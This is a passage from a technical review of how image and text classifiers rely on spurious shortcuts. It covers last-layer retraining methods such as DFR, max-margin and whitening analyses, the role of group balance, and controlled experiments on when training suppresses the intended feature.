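A new linear layer can only use information already in φ(x), but DFR's accuracy might still come more from the balanced images than from the original training. To check this, Kirichenko and colleagues trained the entire ResNet-50 from scratch on the balanced validation images. Its worst-group accuracy was 35.6% on Waterbirds and 77.8% on CelebA. When they instead started from ImageNet weights and trained all the layers on the same images, accuracy rose to 89.3% and 84.4%, still below DFR. The standard training on unbalanced data had therefore improved the representation, even though it also taught the network the shortcut.

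The improvement on Waterbirds may be small, because a last layer fitted to an ImageNet network not trained on Waterbirds already reached 88.7%, compared with 73.1% on CelebA.

The original classifier's worst-group accuracy is a poor guide to what its representation contains. Kirichenko and colleagues trained networks on Waterbirds with eight combinations of learning rate, weight penalty, batch size and image augmentation. The networks' worst-group accuracy ranged from 24.1% to 76.5% before DFR and from 88.0% to 93.1% after it. The network that started at 24.1% reached 88.0%.

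DFR also worked on networks trained without any minority examples. In this variant, Kirichenko and colleagues removed the small groups from the data for the first stage, then fitted the last layer to a balanced subset of the full training set:

| Worst-group accuracy | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained without the small groups | 31.9% | 21.7% | 66.0% | 8.4% |
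| Same network, new last layer | 89.9% | 89.0% | 73.0% | 66.5% |

In the first-stage data from CivilComments, every toxic comment mentioned a group and no non-toxic comment did, so mentioning a group predicted the label perfectly. A linear classifier could still recover much of the distinction between toxic and non-toxic comments from the representation learned on this data.

These results suggest that methods designed to protect small groups may not need to teach the network better features. Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues tested this in *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2022) by applying last-layer retraining to networks trained in different ways. The features from standard training were highly competitive with those from specialised group-robustness methods. The choice of architecture and pretraining had a large effect on feature quality.

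### Earlier and concurrent work

The idea of retraining only the classifier came from work on a different problem, *long-tailed* datasets, in which a few classes have many images and most have few. This imbalance biases a network towards the common classes. Kang, Xie and colleagues (2019), in *Decoupling Representation and Classifier for Long-Tailed Recognition*, found that ordinary sampling of the training images still produced the best representations. To correct the bias, they retrained the classifier while sampling equally from every class, or rescaled its weights.

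Balancing the classes doesn't remove a shortcut within a class, because most waterbirds still appear on water. When Kirichenko and colleagues applied Kang and colleagues' class-balanced retraining, they got worst-group accuracy of 74.5% on Waterbirds and 52.9% on CelebA. Learning one scaling factor per class gave 40.0% and 35.6%.

Menon, Rawat and Kumar had already applied classifier retraining to small subgroups in 2020, along with adjustments to the decision threshold. According to Kirichenko and colleagues, the main difference from DFR is that Menon and colleagues reused training data to fit the new classifier. DFR does worse with reused training data, scoring 80.7% on CelebA instead of 88.3%. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (Hill, LaBonte and colleagues, 2025) attributes the gains from last-layer retraining mainly to better group balance in the held-out data,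 and concludes that DFR probably sets an upper limit on the performance of versions that don't use group labels.

Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2022), in *Domain-Adjusted Regression*, reached a similar conclusion at the same time as Kirichenko and colleagues, but for *domain generalization*, where a network trains on several kinds of image, or domains, and then has to classify images from a new one. They trained a ResNet-50 on the training domains, froze it, and fitted a linear classifier to its features using images from all the domains, including the new one. They called this "cheating" because a real system would have no labelled images from the new domain, and did it only to find out how well a linear classifier could do with those features.

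The linear classifier usually did about as well as a whole network trained on all the domains, although it fell about 5 points short on a few of them. It beat the best methods without access to the new domain by roughly 10–15%. Giving the linear classifier the same access did not ensure good accuracy when the network had only general pretraining. The network must therefore have learned features from the training domains that were also useful in the new one. Rosenfeld and colleagues add that a representation can be sufficient for the task without containing meaningful semantic features. Their result shows that the class can be decoded in new conditions, but not whether the network represents the property people have in mind.

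### Remaining reliance on the shortcut

High worst-group accuracy after DFR doesn't mean that the new classifier ignores the shortcut. Chew and Wang (2026), in *Deep Attention Reweighting*, measured the remaining influence on images that join a small photograph, which determines the label, to a handwritten digit, which serves as the shortcut. They replaced either the photograph or the digit with one from another image and recorded how much the network's outputs changed. If the changes are E_photo and E_digit, the photograph's share of the influence is

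E_photo / (E_photo + E_digit),

averaged over images. It was 69.9% after standard training and 81.6% after DFR. A network trained on images in which the digit did not predict the label reached 95.6%, which is a realistic ceiling. DFR thus covered a little less than half of the distance.

Chew and Wang blame average pooling. Before pooling, most positions in the network's activation maps responded mainly to either the photograph or the digit. After pooling, each entry of φ(x) mixes responses to both. Chew and Wang replaced the plain average with a learned weighting of positions and fitted it together with the last layer on balanced data, which raised the photograph's share to 95.2%. When the shortcut and the intended feature covered exactly the same area, as with coloured digits, the weighting did no better than DFR.

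A linear layer can cancel the shortcut even when entries of the representation mix it with the intended feature, if the representation contains suitable combinations and the balanced data are sufficient to find them. For example, if c is the intended feature and s is the shortcut, adding the entries c + s and c − s gives 2c. Mixed entries alone therefore don't explain why some shortcut influence remains after DFR. In these networks, the fit did not find a clean combination, but one may still have existed.

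Some information may also be lost before the last layer. In *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024) retrained a classifier on features selected from all the layers and report significantly better worst-group accuracy on several benchmarks. DFR therefore gives a lower bound on what a linear classifier can recover from all the network's layers.

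### Backgrounds in ImageNet

Waterbirds is an artificial dataset, so Kirichenko and colleagues also studied a network trained on ordinary photographs. They used ImageNet-9, which sorts part of ImageNet into nine broad classes. One version, Mixed-Rand, puts each object on a random background. Because ImageNet-9 has different classes from ImageNet, they first took a frozen ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet and fitted a baseline last layer to 45,000 of the original images. The baseline classified 92% of objects correctly on a black background but only 86% on random backgrounds.

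A last layer fitted to Mixed-Rand images instead did significantly better on random backgrounds, black backgrounds, and backgrounds taken from paintings. When Kirichenko and colleagues added the original images to the fitting data, accuracy on ordinary photographs dropped only slightly. They attribute the drop to the fact that backgrounds help identify objects in such photographs.

They measured reliance on the background more directly by changing the background of each test image in seven ways. The baseline gave the same answer as before the change in 87.5% of cases. This rose to 92.4% with a last layer fitted to Mixed-Rand images alone, and to 93.1% with one fitted to both kinds.

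They also report how often the classifiers named the background's class instead of the object's on Mixed-Rand images. This fell from 14.8% for the baseline to between 11% and 12% after DFR. The count probably includes images whose background came from the object's own class, because the baseline misclassified only about 14% of these images in total. If the backgrounds came evenly from all nine classes, the two classes would match in 11.1% of images. Even a classifier that ignored backgrounds would then score about 11%, so DFR's modest improvement would have removed nearly all of the measured effect.

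### Retraining on stylised images

Texture is a harder case. In Stylized-ImageNet texture no longer predicts the class, so the images can serve as balanced data. Kirichenko and colleagues froze an ImageNet ResNet-50 and fitted new last layers to stylised images, with and without the original photographs. They compared these with networks trained throughout on the same data:

| Trained part and data | Shape bias | ImageNet accuracy |
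|---|---|---|
| Whole network, photographs | 21.4% | 76.0% |
| Whole network, stylised images | 81.4% | 60.3% |
| Whole network, both | 34.7% | 74.6% |
| Last layer only, stylised images | 34.0% | 65.1% |
| Last layer only, both | 30.6% | 74.5% |

Retraining the last layer on stylised images alone produced about a fifth of the increase in shape bias that came from training the whole network on them. With both kinds of image, it produced about 70%. The shortfall was large only when the comparison network had never trained on ordinary textures. Kirichenko and colleagues also retrained the last layer of a vision transformer, a different type of image network, on both kinds of image. Its shape bias rose only from 36% to 39.9%.

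The representation may contain too little shape information for a new last layer to do better, since pooling has already removed some of it.

The new last layer may also respond to texture, because an entry of φ(x) might respond both to the outline of an elephant and to elephant skin. Stylised images contain the outline but not the skin, so fitting the layer to them can give this entry a large weight without any penalty for its response to skin. In a cue-conflict image of a cat with elephant skin, the entry raises the score for "elephant". Training a network on stylised images from the start does little to produce such a response. The shape probes of Hermann and colleagues did not have this problem because they were fitted directly to cue-conflict images, where relying on texture produced errors.

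A shape bias of 34.0% therefore depends on both how much shape information the new layer can use and how much texture still interferes, so it is not an upper limit on the shape information in the representation. Accuracy on unseen stylised images would measure that information more directly, because the original textures could no longer affect the prediction.

Changes to the test images give further evidence that the limit is higher. *Signal Strength and Noise Drive Feature Preference in CNN Image Classifiers* (2022) reports a version of the grey-background test for texture, again using an ImageNet ResNet-50 without retraining. Removing the texture outside the object raised shape bias from 21.4% to 66.3%. Shrinking the object to half its size as well raised it to 87.7%.

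The study also reports the share of images for which the network predicted either the shape or the texture class. Multiplying this share by the shape bias shows that the network predicted the shape class for about 14% of the original images, 44% of the masked ones and 50% of those with shrunken objects. Its original last layer can use shape much more often than the standard test suggests. Some of the increase may come from a clearer outline against an empty background rather than from weaker competition from texture.

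### Shape-ResNet-50

Geirhos and colleagues trained one ResNet-50 on photographs and stylised images together, then continued training it on photographs alone. The resulting network, Shape-ResNet-50, was more accurate on ImageNet than an ordinary ResNet-50 (76.8% against 76.0%) and transferred better to another vision task. Yet Kirichenko and colleagues measured its shape bias at 20.5%, slightly below the ordinary network's 21.4%. They suggest that Shape-ResNet-50 had learned better shape features but that its last layer still gave more weight to texture.

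Better transfer is weak evidence for better shape features, because the additional training images may have improved the network in other ways. A later measurement by Kim and colleagues is more direct evidence. They also found nearly the same shape bias in the two networks, with Shape-ResNet-50 slightly ahead. But when they used their own, clearer images, Shape-ResNet-50 had a ranking score of 0.68 for shapes, compared with 0.56 for the ordinary ResNet-50. Its score for textures was slightly lower, 0.54 against 0.57. These scores come from the networks' outputs, so the additional shape information reached the output of Shape-ResNet-50, but the network still usually classified by texture when shape and texture conflicted.

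## Why the last layer favours the shortcut, and what balanced data changes

Last-layer retraining can only work if more than one setting of the last layer fits the task and some settings rely on the shortcut less than others. Standard training usually ends with a setting that relies heavily on the shortcut. This depends partly on the training images and partly on how training selects one set of weights from the many that fit them. Sagawa and colleagues' network labelled every Waterbirds training image correctly, and a last layer that relied on the bird could have done the same.

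### The max-margin classifier

With labels y = +1 and −1, the *margin* of an image is y(w·φ(x) + b). It is positive when the predicted label is right, and it grows as the score moves further to the correct side. Training data are *linearly separable* if some w and b give every image a positive margin. In that case infinitely many do. The *max-margin classifier* is the one with the smallest weights that give every training image a margin of at least 1:

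minimise Σⱼ wⱼ² subject to yᵢ(w·φ(xᵢ) + b) ≥ 1 for every image i.

The loss in logistic regression on an image with margin m is log(1 + exp(−m)), which never reaches zero. Without a penalty on the size of the weights, gradient descent on separable data therefore keeps enlarging them. As the margins grow, the images with the smallest margins account for nearly all the remaining loss, so training turns w towards the direction that gives those images the largest margin relative to the length of w. Soudry and colleagues proved in 2018 that the direction of w converges to that of the max-margin classifier. Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026) use this result in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* to explain why a linear classifier fitted to a network's representation tends to rely on shortcuts.

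### Two perfect predictors

Suppose a representation has two entries, c = ±1 for the intended feature and s = ±5 for the shortcut, and both match the label in every training image. With b = 0, a margin of 1 requires w_c + 5w_s = 1. These weights all achieve it:

| Weights (w_c, w_s) | Sum of squares |
|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 |
| (0, 1/5) | 0.040 |
| (1/26, 5/26) | 0.038 |

The last row is the max-margin solution. The intended feature contributes 1/26 to the margin, and the shortcut contributes 5 × 5/26 = 25/26, or 96%. The classifier still uses the intended feature, but when the two features conflict, the margin is 1/26 − 25/26 = −24/26, so the shortcut always determines the label.

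Both features predict the label perfectly, so the shortcut contributes more to the margin only because of its larger scale. A larger entry needs a smaller weight to have the same effect on the score. If s took the values ±B, it would supply B²/(1 + B²) of the margin, or 50% for B = 1 and 80% for B = 2.

Gradient descent produces this preference in its first step. In this example, every training image equals (1, 5) times its label, so when the weights start at zero, every step moves them along (1, 5) and keeps their ratio at 1 to 5.

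Some evidence suggests that shortcuts have a large scale in real representations. Lampinen found that simple and early-learned features take up more of a representation, and distances in ResNet-50's representation mostly reflect texture. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) separates how well a feature predicts the label from its "availability", roughly how easily a network can extract it. Scale is a simple form of availability. Vision networks in that study relied on non-core features more than those features' predictive value justified.

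### Fitting the counterexamples with noise

Most shortcuts have exceptions in the training data. In the two-entry example, a single exception would remove the shortcut's influence. An image with c = +1 and s = −5 adds the requirement w_c − 5w_s ≥ 1, and the smallest weights that satisfy both conditions are (1, 0). Waterbirds has 240 exceptions, but they don't remove the shortcut's influence.

One explanation is that a real representation has many more entries, which a classifier can use to fit the exceptions individually. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) studied this with artificial data in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*. Each example had one entry equal to the label, a shortcut entry of ±10 that matched the label 90% of the time, and 298 entries of random noise. They fitted a linear classifier to 1,000 examples and tested it on data where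 the shortcut matched the label only 10% of the time.

The classifier labelled all the training examples correctly but fewer than 40% of the test examples, even after 50,000 passes through the data. Test accuracy was about 90% where the shortcut agreed with the label and about 30% where it didn't. The classifier had used the shortcut for most of the training set and memorised the noise in the exceptions.

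Memorising works because the noise patterns of different examples are nearly perpendicular. Suppose the noise weights are a sum of the exceptions' noise patterns, each multiplied by its label. Each exception's own pattern then adds to its margin in proportion to the number of dimensions, d. Its effect on other examples is random in sign and grows only as √d. With enough dimensions, the classifier can correct the exceptions without disturbing the rest.

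Puli and colleagues proved that the max-margin classifier depends more on the shortcut than on the perfect feature under three conditions. The k exceptions must make up less than a tenth of the n examples, d must be at least C₁k log(3n) for some constant C₁, and the shortcut's scale must exceed a constant times √(d/k). The result can hold even when the classifier has fewer weights than there are examples.

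The theorem may not cover the paper's experiment. With about 100 exceptions among 1,000 examples, k log(3n) is about 800, so 300 dimensions are enough only if C₁ is below about 0.37. The classifier may rely on the shortcut partly because of how quickly it learned the larger entry, rather than because of the final max-margin solution.

### High-variance directions and whitening

In a real representation, the bird and the background don't have an entry each. Holstege and colleagues therefore describe scale by the variance of the data along each direction in the representation. They use the directions along which the data vary without correlation, the eigenvectors of the covariance matrix. Let λₖ be the variance along direction k, and let vₖ be the change in score when an image moves by one standard deviation in that direction. The quantity that the max-margin classifier minimises is then

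Σⱼ wⱼ² = Σₖ vₖ² / λₖ.

A high-variance direction needs a smaller weight to have the same influence on the score, so it adds less to the sum of squared weights. Logistic regression with an ordinary penalty on squared weights also favours high-variance directions, because the penalty is a multiple of this sum. The argument therefore doesn't depend on training all the way to the max-margin solution.

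*Whitening* removes the preference. It centres the data, removes correlations between directions and rescales each direction to variance 1, so the sum becomes Σₖ vₖ². Standardisation, which rescales the original entries one at a time, doesn't remove the preference because the entries remain correlated.

Neither standardisation nor whitening can determine which feature the classifier uses if the features never disagree in the training data. In the example with two perfect predictors, standardisation would make the features contribute equally, so the score would be zero whenever they conflict. Whitening would change nothing, because all the training images lie on one line through (1, 5) and there is no second direction to rescale.

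Holstege and colleagues worked out what whitening does when the features disagree in some of the training data. In their artificial data, the intended feature is the label plus Gaussian noise of variance σ². The shortcut is γ times an attribute with the same amount of noise, where the attribute has correlation ρ with the label, strictly between 0 and 1. There are also q independent noise entries. Their Theorem 1 assumes equal numbers of both labels and lets q and the number of examples n grow together, with q/n approaching a constant ψ greater than 1. With ζ = 1 + σ², the max-margin weights after whitening, converted back to the original scale, approach

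w_c = (ζ − ρ²)/(ζ² − ρ²) and w_s = ρσ²/(γ(ζ² − ρ²)).

For σ = 0.1, γ = 5 and ρ = 0.8, meaning the attribute matches the label 90% of the time, w_c is about 0.973 and w_s about 0.0042. Multiplying w_s by γ gives the shortcut's contribution to the score, about 0.021. When the two features disagree, the intended feature therefore almost always determines the prediction. A larger γ doesn't increase the shortcut's contribution, because w_s shrinks in proportion.

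The result depends on having exceptions, because the formulas approach equal contributions of about 0.5 each as ρ approaches 1. The noise entries also matter when q is close to n. By the theorem, they add a variance of σ²w_c/(ψ − 1) to a new example's score. For ψ = 1.2 the standard deviation is 0.22, which is small compared with 0.973, but it grows without limit as ψ approaches 1. Holstege and colleagues also saw whitening fail near q = n in simulations, and used an adjusted estimate of the variances in their main experiments to limit the problem.

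They then tested whitening on real representations. They trained a ResNet-50 on Waterbirds and fitted a new last layer to the same training images, using no group labels. They set the penalty using validation images that were as unbalanced as the training images. Whitening raised worst-group accuracy by 13.5 percentage points compared with no preprocessing and 23.6 points compared with standardisation. It also helped on CelebA.

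On MultiNLI the difference was not statistically significant. Whitening shifted the classifier towards lower-variance directions, but this didn't help the worst group. Holstege and colleagues suggest that negation words may not be a simple feature and may be needed for the task. Whitening counteracts a preference for high-variance directions, so it reduces reliance on a shortcut only if the shortcut lies along those directions.

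Whitening is closely related to a proposal by Puli and colleagues, who favour classifiers that give every example the same margin. On whitened data, the max-margin classifier minimises the average squared margin while keeping every margin at 1 or more, which discourages unnecessarily large margins. In Puli and colleagues' artificial data, a classifier that uses only the perfect feature gives every example the same margin. It is the only classifier that does so when there are fewer entries than examples. When there are more, a classifier can also equalise the margins by using noise.

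### Gradient starvation

Scale also affects which features a network learns. For an image with margin m, the gradient of the logistic loss is proportional to 1/(1 + exp(m)). This factor is 0.5 at a margin of 0 and 0.007 at a margin of 5. Once the shortcut gives most images a large margin, those images contribute little to further learning, even if the network has not yet learned the intended feature. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the name *gradient starvation* for the way frequent features slow the learning of rarer ones.

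In *Gradient Starvation*, Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020) trained a network with 500 hidden units to separate two classes of points in a plane. The network used both the horizontal and vertical positions of the points. After a small shift in the points made it possible to separate the classes by horizontal position alone, the network ignored the vertical position. Longer training, other optimisers and several forms of regularisation didn't change this.

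Their remedy, spectral decoupling, penalises large squared outputs. Holstege and colleagues show that, for a linear classifier on centred data, one version of spectral decoupling is equivalent to penalised logistic regression on whitened data. Both methods counteract the advantage of high-variance directions, but whitening a trained network's representation cannot add a feature that the network did not learn because of gradient starvation.

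According to *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025), a network that has used the shortcut to fit most images then overfits the remaining exceptions, as in Puli and colleagues' experiment. This does not establish how much of the intended feature the network learns. DFR relies on the assumption that standard training has learned both features, and *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) notes that this assumption lacks a theoretical justification. In the two-layer network that paper analyses, the shortcut competes with the intended feature and eventually suppresses it.

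### Retraining on unbalanced data

LaBonte and colleagues reported in 2023 that retraining the last layer on held-out data with the same group imbalance as the training set improved worst-group accuracy, which they called a "free lunch". Under the max-margin account, this retraining should bring the shortcut back. Hill and colleagues set out to explain the improvement.

Their first hypothesis involved *neural collapse*, in which the representations of all training images in a class contract towards the class average. Large groups dominate that average, so a last layer fitted to collapsed representations would favour them. The representations of held-out images would not have collapsed, so retraining on them might produce a max-margin classifier that treated the groups more equally.

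In this hypothesis the max-margin classifier removes reliance on the shortcut, whereas in Puli and colleagues' account it causes that reliance. Either can happen, depending on the data. Hill and colleagues cite a theorem by Chaudhuri and colleagues in which, under certain conditions on the distribution, the max-margin classifier approaches the best worst-group accuracy as the amount of data grows. Similarly, one exception is enough to remove the shortcut in the two-entry example, where there is no noise to memorise. With many noise dimensions and few exceptions, the max-margin classifier can favour the shortcut instead.

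Hill and colleagues tested the hypothesis on Waterbirds, CelebA, CivilComments and MultiNLI, and the evidence did not support it:

- They measured the spread of representations within classes relative to the spread between classes, which falls to zero under complete collapse. It dropped in the first few passes through the data and then stayed fairly constant, even after more than three times the usual amount of training. The values for training and held-out data were within a factor of ten of each other.
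- On the three datasets where they tracked convergence, the retrained layer had still not reached the max-margin solution after ten times the usual number of steps.
- A group's smallest margin in the held-out data was a poor guide to its test accuracy. The correlations were between 0.27 and 0.29 on Waterbirds and close to zero on CivilComments.

The slow convergence also restricts what the max-margin theory can explain about real last layers, because the theory describes the limit of training and training usually stops well before reaching it. However, large-scale features also have an advantage in the first steps of training and in penalised regression, so their advantage doesn't depend on reaching the limit.

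### Varying the group ratio

Hill and colleagues then tested whether retraining helps because the held-out data are better balanced. They set the group ratio (the size of the minority groups divided by that of the majority groups) to 0.05, 0.1, 0.2, 0.5 or 1.0 separately for the original training data and the held-out data. They kept the amount of data in each stage constant and the classes equally frequent. For a fair comparison, they added the held-out images to the training data of the network that was not retrained.

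Retraining gave significant gains only when the held-out data had a higher group ratio than the training data. When the held-out ratio was lower, retraining tended to reduce worst-group accuracy. At a given ratio, retraining also gave about the same accuracy as training the whole network, most clearly on CivilComments.

Across the experiment, worst-group accuracy with and without retraining was strongly correlated. The average correlation was above 0.99 on CivilComments, about 0.93 on Waterbirds, 0.80 on MultiNLI and 0.74 on CelebA, where individual coefficients ranged from 0.35 to 0.93. Because a correlation shows only that the two accuracies rise and fall together, the direct comparison of ratios is better evidence that balance produces the gain.

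Equal groups are not always best. On MultiNLI, worst-group accuracy fell as the ratio approached 1, which Hill and colleagues attribute to the dataset needing more majority-group examples. In a repeat of the experiment on Waterbirds and CelebA with Swin-Tiny, a small vision transformer, retraining again tended to help only when the held-out data were better balanced.

Hill and colleagues leave open how a better group ratio changes the weights on the two features. An extension of the earlier example suggests one mechanism. Take 100 training images with c = ±1 and s = ±5, and give each image a private entry that equals 10 for that image and 0 for all others. The private entries stand for details that a classifier could memorise. The max-margin solution then depends on how many images have conflicting features:

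| Images that agree / conflict | Intended feature's contribution | Shortcut's contribution | Margin on a new conflicting image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95 / 5 | 0.18 | 0.71 | −0.53 |
| 90 / 10 | 0.28 | 0.56 | −0.28 |
| 80 / 20 | 0.40 | 0.35 | +0.05 |
| 50 / 50 | 0.50 | 0 | +0.50 |

The private entries supply the rest of the margin of 1 that each image needs. With only five conflicting images, memorising them takes little weight, and the shortcut reduces the weight needed for the other 95. With 50 conflicting and 50 agreeing images, any use of the shortcut that raises the margin on one half lowers it equally on the other, so the shortcut's weight falls to zero. The features and their scales are the same in every row.

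The number of images matters as well as their balance. Discarding 90 of the 95 agreeing images would leave five of each kind and also reduce the shortcut's contribution to zero. But the intended feature's contribution would be only 0.09, because the classifier can easily memorise ten images. This is one reason a small balanced set needs regularisation, which DFR used on Waterbirds.

### Balancing without group labels

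The "free lunch" had appeared without group labels, so the finding about group balance made it harder to understand. Hill and colleagues traced it to differences in how the earlier experiments treated the two stages.

LaBonte and colleagues balanced the classes during retraining, so that waterbirds and landbirds, for example, counted equally. They also balanced them in the first stage, by sampling examples from the smaller class more often. On CelebA and CivilComments, training a whole network this way is unstable and lowers its worst-group accuracy, so retraining had a weak baseline to improve on. On Waterbirds, they retrained on half of the validation set, which has balanced backgrounds. When Hill and colleagues retrained without class balancing, on held-out data with the same group ratio as the training data, worst-group accuracy did not clearly improve on any of the four datasets.

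Balancing the classes can also partly balance the groups. In CelebA's training set, 1,387 of the 162,770 people are blond men, or 0.9%. Randomly discarding people without blond hair until the two classes are equal raises this share to 2.9%. The share of men who are blond rises from 2% to about 11%, so being a man becomes weaker evidence against blond hair.

The same procedure can do harm elsewhere. On Waterbirds, discarding landbirds until the classes are equal cuts the number of landbirds on water from 184 to about 56. Hill and colleagues found that losing these minority examples lowers the accuracy of a whole network trained on the reduced set. MultiNLI's classes are already balanced, so class balancing has nothing to correct, and a whole network trained in the standard way did better there than any retrained version.

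Automatic feature reweighting (AFR), which Qiu and colleagues introduced in 2023, balances groups more directly. It keeps all the held-out images but gives more weight to those that the original network classifies badly. If p̂ᵢ is the probability the network assigned to the correct label of image i, that image's weight is proportional to

β · exp(−γp̂ᵢ),

where β is 1 divided by the number of held-out images in its class, and γ here is a setting that controls the strength of the reweighting.

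Suppose the original network assigns a probability of 0.95 to the correct label when bird and background agree and 0.05 when they conflict. With γ = 3, a conflicting image gets about 15 times the weight of an image in the same class whose bird and background agree. If 5% of the images conflict, they carry 44% of the total weight, close to an even split. The method thus uses the network's errors in place of group labels. With γ = 0, it reduces to class-balanced retraining.

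This works only on images that the network has not memorised. A network may assign high probabilities to the correct labels of nearly all the exceptions in its training images, and AFR would then weight them much like the other images.

Unlike selecting new data, reweighting doesn't change the solution that logistic regression approaches on separable data, because that solution is the max-margin classifier, and the conditions that define it contain no weights. *Thumb on the Scale* (Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar, 2025) studied last-layer retraining with held-out data that are not separable, where weights do matter. It analysed unequal classes rather than groups, using Gaussian data and a squared-error loss.

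Let π be the share of the smaller class and δ the number of dimensions divided by the number of examples. The usual weight for the smaller class is (1 − π)/π, which makes both classes count equally. Stromberg and colleagues found that equal errors require a weight of

(1 − π)/π + ((1 − π)/π − 1) · δ/(2π − δ),

provided δ is less than 2π. For a class share of 20% and δ = 0.2, the weight should be 7 rather than 4. Beyond the limit δ = 2π, no weight made the errors equal in their simulations. In tests on CelebA and pictures of aircraft and trucks, the best weight for the smaller class likewise increased as the held-out set shrank.

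In Hill and colleagues' experiments, when balancing the classes made training a whole network unstable, fitting a new last layer to class-balanced data could recover the accuracy of the best class-balanced network. The original network had therefore retained features that a linear classifier could use, despite its poor accuracy. In three combinations of balancing methods, retraining the last layer beat every whole network by at least one standard deviation, so group balance may not account for all of the benefit of retraining.

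### What the new data determine

The experiments with group ratios show that retraining does not inherently correct a shortcut. A new last layer moves towards the intended feature when it is fitted to balanced images, but it tends to rely more on the shortcut when the images are less balanced than the original training set. The representation limits which classifiers retraining can produce, and the new data determine which of those it does produce.

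The researchers who assemble the data therefore choose the intended feature, by labelling images according to the bird and including enough landbirds on water and waterbirds on land to make the background useless for predicting the label. The background could equally well be the intended feature, as Kirichenko and colleagues' reversed task showed. DFR's success on Waterbirds shows that the bird was decodable, but the preference for it over the background comes from the balanced images.

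## Controlled experiments on when the intended feature is missing

Balanced data can help a classifier use the intended feature only if its representation contains that feature. The Waterbirds networks did represent it, but most of them started from ImageNet weights that already distinguished many birds. To find out when standard training itself produces the intended feature, researchers have built datasets in which they control how reliable each feature is and how hard it is to compute.

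### Shape, texture and colour

In *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) generated pictures of single objects in every combination of ten shapes, ten textures and ten colours. They trained AlexNet and ResNet-50 from random weights to classify one of these properties, then froze the networks and fitted linear probes for all three. The probes used images in which the properties were uncorrelated, and probes on untrained networks served as a baseline.

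Before training, colour was the easiest property to decode, followed by shape and then texture. A probe could decode colour perfectly from an untrained ResNet-50. Training a network on one property made that property easier to decode, unless a probe could already decode it perfectly. It made the other two harder to decode, although probes still did better than chance. Hermann and Lampinen call a feature *suppressed* when it is harder to decode after training than before.

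In another experiment, two of the properties agreed in every training image, so either was enough to predict the label. This resembles a shortcut without exceptions. After training, one property was always much more decodable than the other. Colour was more decodable than shape, and shape more than texture, the same order as in the untrained networks.

Training sometimes suppressed the property that the classifier did not rely on, even though that property predicted every label. In AlexNet, limited capacity might have contributed, because Hermann and Lampinen had narrowed its fully connected layers to 29 units each. But training also suppressed shape in ResNet-50's pooled representation, which has 2,048 entries.

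Hermann and Lampinen then let one property determine the label and varied how often a second property agreed with it. After training, the second property was generally no more decodable than it had been in the untrained network. It rose slightly above that level only when the two properties agreed about 90% of the time. So a property that predicted the label in most images became little more decodable when another property predicted it perfectly.

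### An easy feature and a hard one

The next experiment used strings of 32 binary digits instead of images. A single linear layer could compute the easy feature from the first 16 digits. The hard feature was the exclusive-or (XOR) of two of the other digits, which equals 1 if exactly one of them is 1. No linear layer can compute the XOR, because neither digit alone carries any information about it.

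Hermann and Lampinen trained a small fully connected network on 256 examples. The hard feature matched the label in 90% of the examples, and they varied how often the easy feature matched it from 50% to 100%. They measured how much the network relied on each feature by testing it on data in which the other feature was unrelated to the label.

The network relied on the hard feature when the easy one was a poor predictor. By the time the easy feature matched the label in 80% of examples, the network relied more on it, even though the hard feature was still the better predictor.

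Probes could reliably decode the hard feature only when the network relied on it, so here there was no gap between what the network represented and what it used. Probes with a hidden layer, fitted to 2,048 examples, did little better than linear ones. Even when the associated feature did not predict the label, the network kept some information about the input digits, though it did not compute the feature. A probe could then recover a single digit with about 80% accuracy. If a probe recovered both digits at that rate with independent errors, their XOR would be right only 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²).

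Lack of capacity is an unlikely explanation, because a network trained to report both features learned to represent both. The easy feature had an advantage before training. In one set of runs, a probe could decode it from the untrained network with about 75% accuracy but could not decode the hard feature above chance. The network learned the easy feature first, even though it matched the label in only 65% of examples. As the network then learned the hard feature, it relied less on the easy one, which also became less decodable.

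### Digits above harder pictures

Kirichenko and colleagues ran a comparable test with images. In their *Dominoes* datasets, the top half of each image is a handwritten 0 or 1, which serves as the shortcut. The bottom half determines the label and comes from one of three pairs: the digits 7 and 9, a coat and a dress from Fashion-MNIST (small greyscale images), or a car and a truck from CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs).

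Kirichenko and colleagues trained a ResNet-20, a small convolutional network, from random weights on images whose two halves agreed 95%, 99% or 100% of the time. They then fitted a new last layer to group-balanced images and measured its worst-group accuracy.

At 95% and 99%, the new last layer could decode the lower picture almost as well as a network trained and tested on that picture alone, so one exception in a hundred was enough for the network to represent it. A network that uses only the digit has a high loss on every exception, so learning to distinguish the lower pictures still reduces the loss. The network did not just memorise the exceptions, because then the new last layer would have done worse on unseen images.

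At 100%, the original networks labelled every image in the worst group by the digit, so their worst-group accuracy was 0% on all three datasets. A new last layer still achieved high worst-group accuracy when the lower half was a digit or a piece of clothing, but not when it was a car or truck.

These results need a baseline, because features learned from one kind of picture can help with another. Kirichenko and colleagues trained a network on the top digit alone, then fitted a new last layer to full images. This network had never seen the lower pictures while its representation was forming:

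| Lower half | New last layer, network trained on the top digit only | New last layer, network trained on both halves, 100% agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 7 or 9 | 92.5% | 99% |
| Coat or dress | 92.1% | About the same |
| Car or truck | 61.4% | About the same |

The baseline for clothing is high probably because a coat and a dress differ in coarse outline, which filters for handwritten strokes can pick up. A convolutional network also applies the same filters to both halves of the image. The coat and dress were therefore decodable at 100% agreement, but this is not evidence that the network learned anything from them. Only the two-digit version shows such learning when the shortcut has no exceptions.

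A similar test used coloured digits. Kirichenko and colleagues sorted the ten digits into five classes and gave each class its own colour in a set share of the training images. They trained a small convolutional network and applied DFR:

| Share of images with the class's colour | Worst-group accuracy, standard training | After DFR |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 85.1% | 93.8% |
| 90% | 66.0% | 92.6% |
| 95% | 40.8% | 91.6% |
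| 99.5% | 0.0% | 80.4% |
| 100% | 0.0% | 77.3% |

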